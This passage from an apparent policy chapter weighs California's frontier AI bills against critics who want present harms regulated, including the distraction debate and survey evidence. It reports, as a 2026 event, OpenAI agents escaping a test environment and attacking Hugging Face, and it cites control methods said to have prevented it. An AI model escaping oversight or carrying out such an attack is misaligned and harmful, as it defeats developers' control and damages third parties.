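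SB 53 may therefore have both a low cost and a low share of harm prevented in the break-even formula. A cheap rule that prevents almost no harm can still cost more than it is worth, unless the information it produces leads to better rules.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The case gives some support to the view that existing law already applies to AI, but a lawsuit of this kind starts after the damage, and a ruling would come later still.

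CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that the state had meanwhile added to its rules by passing what the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI.

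## Critics who want present harms regulated instead

Some of the harshest critics of talk about AGI want AI companies regulated more, and complain that stories about catastrophe make that harder. Opponents of SB 1047 used their arguments. But most of these critics have attacked the justification for frontier laws more than the laws themselves, and one supported the bill.

### Bender, Gebru and the AI Now Institute

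In opposing SB 1047, Lofgren and Eshoo cited congressional testimony that Emily Bender gave in October 2023, before the bill existed. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), she compared ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows stock answers to yes-or-no questions. People learn to ask the toy only questions that its answers fit, and she argued that ChatGPT's users do something similar, supplying the meaning themselves. She called talk of malevolent thinking machines a deflection, because it blames the technology for choices that people make, and a distraction, because it draws attention away from harms already happening. Her examples included discrimination in housing and hiring, surveillance, the exploitation of workers who prepare training data, and the replacement of skilled jobs with insecure gig work.

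She asked Congress to require companies to disclose when people are dealing with an automated system, and to document the system's training data and performance. She also wanted a person or company to be accountable for any harm a system's output causes, a way for people to challenge automated decisions, and public funding for research on technology's social effects.

The testimony does not mention compute thresholds, safety tests or any frontier bill. Her description of ChatGPT as a system that only produces likely next words is out of date, but none of her proposals depends on it. Her point about deflection hardly applies to SB 1047, which put duties on companies. If a company is accountable for any harm from its system's output, it is accountable for a cyberattack as well as a biased hiring decision.

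Bender has since written a book, *The AI Con*, with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, interviewed them on the day the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Bender said that laws protecting workers' right to organize are "a really important kind of AI regulation". Hanna described union contracts that restrict generative AI at work, the best known of which followed the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023. Hanna also described how California gig workers used a privacy law to assert rights over their data. These measures apply to employers as well as AI developers, and would be useful even if every model were mediocre.

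According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has also called warnings of an existential threat a diversion, and says they come from the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. But she and Abeba Birhane both backed the April 2023 statement to European lawmakers, so they wanted duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Their reasons concerned training data and discrimination rather than weapons.

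In 2025 the AI Now Institute made the most detailed case that AGI talk serves the industry. It argued that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investors paying for ever larger models and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. It said the promise also makes technologists, rather than nurses and parents, seem like the experts on medicine or education. The institute argued that warnings about extinction have much the same effect, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China, and that they also reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

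The institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers as evidence that the promise is doubtful. In the survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the proofs and cyberattacks of 2026, and it was only about AGI. The institute's argument about who benefits is stronger because it would hold even if AGI were close.

The chapter takes no position on any frontier bill. But AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (November 2026) opposed a federal bill that would override state and local law, calling it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute objected that the bill would take away the few means that state, local and Tribal authorities have of holding technology companies accountable, and would speed up data center construction in return for token protections for electricity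 customers. It also welcomed the election of candidates who support moratoria on data centers. A broad moratorium would probably constrain frontier developers much more than SB 53's reporting duties do, even though its supporters may have electricity bills in mind.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to one kind of frontier rule. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly and keep people in control of important decisions.

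"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict disastrously with human interests, the most speculative of the risks it discusses. A risk is speculative in this sense if further research might show that the true risk is zero, though it can still deserve that research. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now would settle whether a war will happen.

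Narayanan and Kapoor would reject a break-even calculation for frontier rules. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents and poker players can calculate them from the deck, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method is available for AI catastrophes, so personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They want governments to prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI proves right. This avoids relying on a made-up probability, but someone still has to decide how much testing or reporting is cheap enough to require whichever view is right.

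Their preferred strategy is resilience, meaning action taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think several measures would be useful on any view of AI:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems;
- mandatory reporting of adverse events;
- protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers;
- early-warning systems and help for defenders, such as software developers who use AI to find flaws.

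"AI as Normal Technology" tentatively recommends measures such as encouraging open-weight models and having several regulators instead of one. These would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses for building models, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues against "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies can release. It also argues that governments neglect resilience partly because intervening against AI companies is easier to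 justify than intervening across society.

SB 53 is largely compatible with these critics' position, since it requires disclosure and incident reports and does not let the state block a release. SB 1047 would have been harder for them to accept because it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many scholars opposed SB 1047 because they thought the state was restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others could reasonably reject.

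In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan expected unreliable systems to fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted them with important ones. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in this view, because OpenAI's agents carried it out while still being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking.

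They still put more weight on controlling what agents can do than on training them to have the right goals, and they think known control methods would have prevented the attack. But they now say policymakers should make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In 2025 they had worried that liability could discourage development and that the cause of a harm would often be hard to prove. They also want standards for how AI companies are run, to end the habit of moving fast and breaking things.

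In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so it would be misleading to count them among people who think language models will matter little. They still have doubts about open-ended work and the speed of social change. For example, when they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

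### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus shares many of LeCun's doubts about language models, yet he urged California to pass SB 1047. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (August 2024), he complained that the final amendments had made the bill too weak.

Marcus still thought the bill would make companies more careful. He cited the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's view that AI developers probably already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, but that a duty cannot deter companies that don't know it applies to them. A badly tested AI system can kill people even if it isn't intelligent, and Marcus hoped the law would help avoid situations like the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel tank fires. He also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

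Marcus also worried about distraction, but he did not think it was a reason to reject SB 1047. He called the bill too narrow and feared that legislators would pass it and then decide that AI "has been taken care of". He wanted further laws on bias, disinformation, privacy and employment, and preferred federal ones because a patchwork of state laws could stifle development. His preference for federal laws puts him closer to the technology industry than to the AI Now Institute.

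One reader of the post drew the opposite conclusion from similar doubts. Language models "can't do anything but model language", the reader wrote, and only provide information that people could find elsewhere, so SB 1047 would in effect certify the industry's hype. The objection is that regulation advertises the industry, rather than the usual one that it costs too much. But much of the industry spent months fighting the bill, which suggests it did not want this endorsement. The bill also excluded information that was reasonably available elsewhere, so if the reader was right about the models, their developers would have had little liability to fear.

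The table summarizes these positions.

| Critic | What they want regulated | View of frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bender | Automated decisions, training data, accountability for outputs, working conditions | Rejects the extinction argument; her testimony takes no position on frontier rules |
| Gebru and Birhane | Development of general-purpose models, including data and discrimination | Support duties on developers, for different reasons |
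| AI Now Institute | Corporate power, data centers, AI at work and in public services | Rejects the usual justification; opposes federal preemption |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Disclosure, incident reports, liability for agents, company governance | Support many process rules; oppose licensing and limits on open models |
| Marcus | Catastrophic negligence and a wide range of present harms | Supported SB 1047 as a first step |

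### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

The claim that concern about advanced AI distracts from present harms became prominent again in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion and policy that month. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called chief executives' apocalyptic warnings a misdirection. But at the New Jersey constituents' meeting Barrett described, people asked their representative about both data centers and self-improving machines, so at least there, one concern had not displaced the other.

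The political left is divided over warnings of AI catastrophe. Phillips (2026) observed in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that many on the left dismiss them as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. But Bernie Sanders, a longtime opponent of corporate power, takes the danger seriously enough to want superintelligence banned.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer attention toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. They found little support for either step. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives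 in other industries have dominated policy debates without warning of extinction. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules for frontier AI, so a skeptic may want stronger evidence than their reading of events.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people for three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

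The table shows how ratings differed between people who read the existential-risk headlines and the control group. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for results that might look significant by chance.

| Rating | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
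| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only the −0.42 points toward distraction. It comes from the second survey, and the larger third survey did not reproduce it. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, a 5 percent test would still be expected to produce

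69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

apparent discoveries. In the third survey, participants in every group also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about discrimination or lost jobs. They can't show the effect of years of such coverage, and most participants were probably not legislators or foundation officers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the effects on political agendas, research funding and the choice of experts remain an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

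Attention to AI has not been fixed in any case. Suppose the share devoted to catastrophe rises from e₁ to e₂, while total attention to AI grows by a factor g. Attention to present harms does not fall as long as

g ≥ (1 − e₁) / (1 − e₂).

If catastrophe's share of attention rose from 10 to 40 percent, total attention would need to grow by only half for present harms to get as much as before. Public interest in AI has probably grown far more than that since 2022. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics topics had grown or held steady and that organizations working on them continued to receive funding. This evidence is fairly crude and covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, but it also suggests that present harms did not lose attention.

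Some resources are limited, at least in the short run. A legislative committee has only so many hearing days, and a foundation that gives a grant to test models for bioweapons cannot give the same money to a group studying unfair loan decisions. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent some AI catastrophes. The distraction claim is therefore more plausible for particular budgets and agencies, about which there is much less evidence, than for public opinion.

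Campaigners also have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not kept the public mobilized, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Drawing on earlier evidence and a message test with 1,063 people, they found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners seeking public support for a frontier law might do better to begin with those subjects.

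### Do the two kinds of law compete?

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills on known, present risks in a month, several of them against deepfakes and other fake content, and then vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of catastrophe crowds out everything else. But nobody knows what the legislature would have passed without SB 1047. A stricter law on discrimination, for example, might have received more attention.

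Since then, frontier laws have fared better than laws on present harms. The American Enterprise Institute noted that three states have enacted frontier laws, while Colorado has weakened its law on algorithmic discrimination and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI. The known causes of these setbacks are a lawsuit in Colorado and calls for simpler rules in Europe, so they are weak evidence that frontier concerns distract from present harms. The EU's Code of Practice is better evidence, because it is a frontier rule that made addressing discrimination optional but kept weapons and loss of control compulsory.

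Broad preemption threatens both laws on present harms and laws on frontier AI, which helps explain why the 2025 moratorium united so many opponents. A narrower measure could divide them. A group concerned only with deepfakes, for example, would have had less reason to fight the draft Great American AI Act.

### Opponents who cited present harms

If a bill ignores present harms, that is a good reason to pass another bill, but a weak reason to veto the first one unless the legislature can pass only one. In her August 2024 letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren complained that SB 1047 ignored present harms. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, and did not name a bill on present harms that it should pass instead.

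In her letter, she criticized SB 1047 but supported its protection for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing project for research. She also wrote that she firmly supported governing AI to prevent demonstrable risks, though her votes and sponsorship of particular bills would be better evidence of that than a statement of principle.

NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and R Street asked Newsom for rules on misuse instead of development. To be consistent, they would have to accept some laws against misuse, though not every law that claims to prevent it. Each group's positions on particular deepfake, fraud and discrimination bills, including the ones Newsom signed that September, would show whether they did, but their letter against SB 1047 cannot. R Street also criticized the much lighter SB 53, so its opposition to frontier rules went beyond SB 1047's liability provisions.

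According to Marcus, Wiener replied to Lofgren that SB 1047 was one piece of a puzzle, alongside many other AI bills before the legislature. He had supported several of them, including some on deepfakes. Like Encode Justice, another supporter of the bill, he did not treat frontier regulation as a substitute for laws on present harms.

### Where the two camps agree and conflict

Protecting whistleblowers has broad support. Lofgren, Marcus, and Narayanan and Kapoor all endorse it, though they disagree over SB 1047. It also appeals to people with opposite fears about AI, because an employee may know that a model leaks medical records or that it has escaped a test environment.

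Liability also has considerable support, though people mean different things by it. Bender wants someone to answer for any harm from an automated system, Marcus wanted companies to know that negligence could be expensive, and Kapoor and Narayanan focus on what agents do. SB 1047's liability was limited to critical harms, so it would not have helped a person wrongly refused a loan by a faulty system.

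Narayanan and Kapoor favor incident reporting, and all three state frontier laws include it, but critics focused on present harms and supporters of frontier regulation would want different incidents reported. A chatbot that defamed thousands of people would fall far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A legislature could keep the same reporting office and add categories for discrimination, fraud and privacy violations, but companies would then have to write many more reports.

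Outside audits could also serve both camps. Getting independent auditors access to a model and its records is often the hard part. Once they have it, they can check whether the model helps with pathogens, repeats private information or treats job applicants differently by race. The documentation of training data and performance that Bender demands would make such audits easier. But a discrimination audit also has to examine how an employer or bank uses the model, which the developer may not know.

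The conflict over open-weight models is much harder to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor think wide access guards against concentrated power and gives good tools to people who protect software. People who fear misuse or loss of control worry that nobody can reverse a release. Both sides may be right about the same model, in which case a legislature has to choose which danger to accept.

Giving a regulator the power to block releases raises a similar disagreement. If only a few large companies can afford to comply, the rule may protect the public from a dangerous model but also strengthen the companies that the AI Now Institute wants to weaken.

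The camps may also disagree about growth. A supporter of frontier rules can welcome new data centers as long as the models trained in them are safe. The AI Now Institute objects to the data centers themselves and the public support behind them, and it would still object to their electricity use even if the models were safe.
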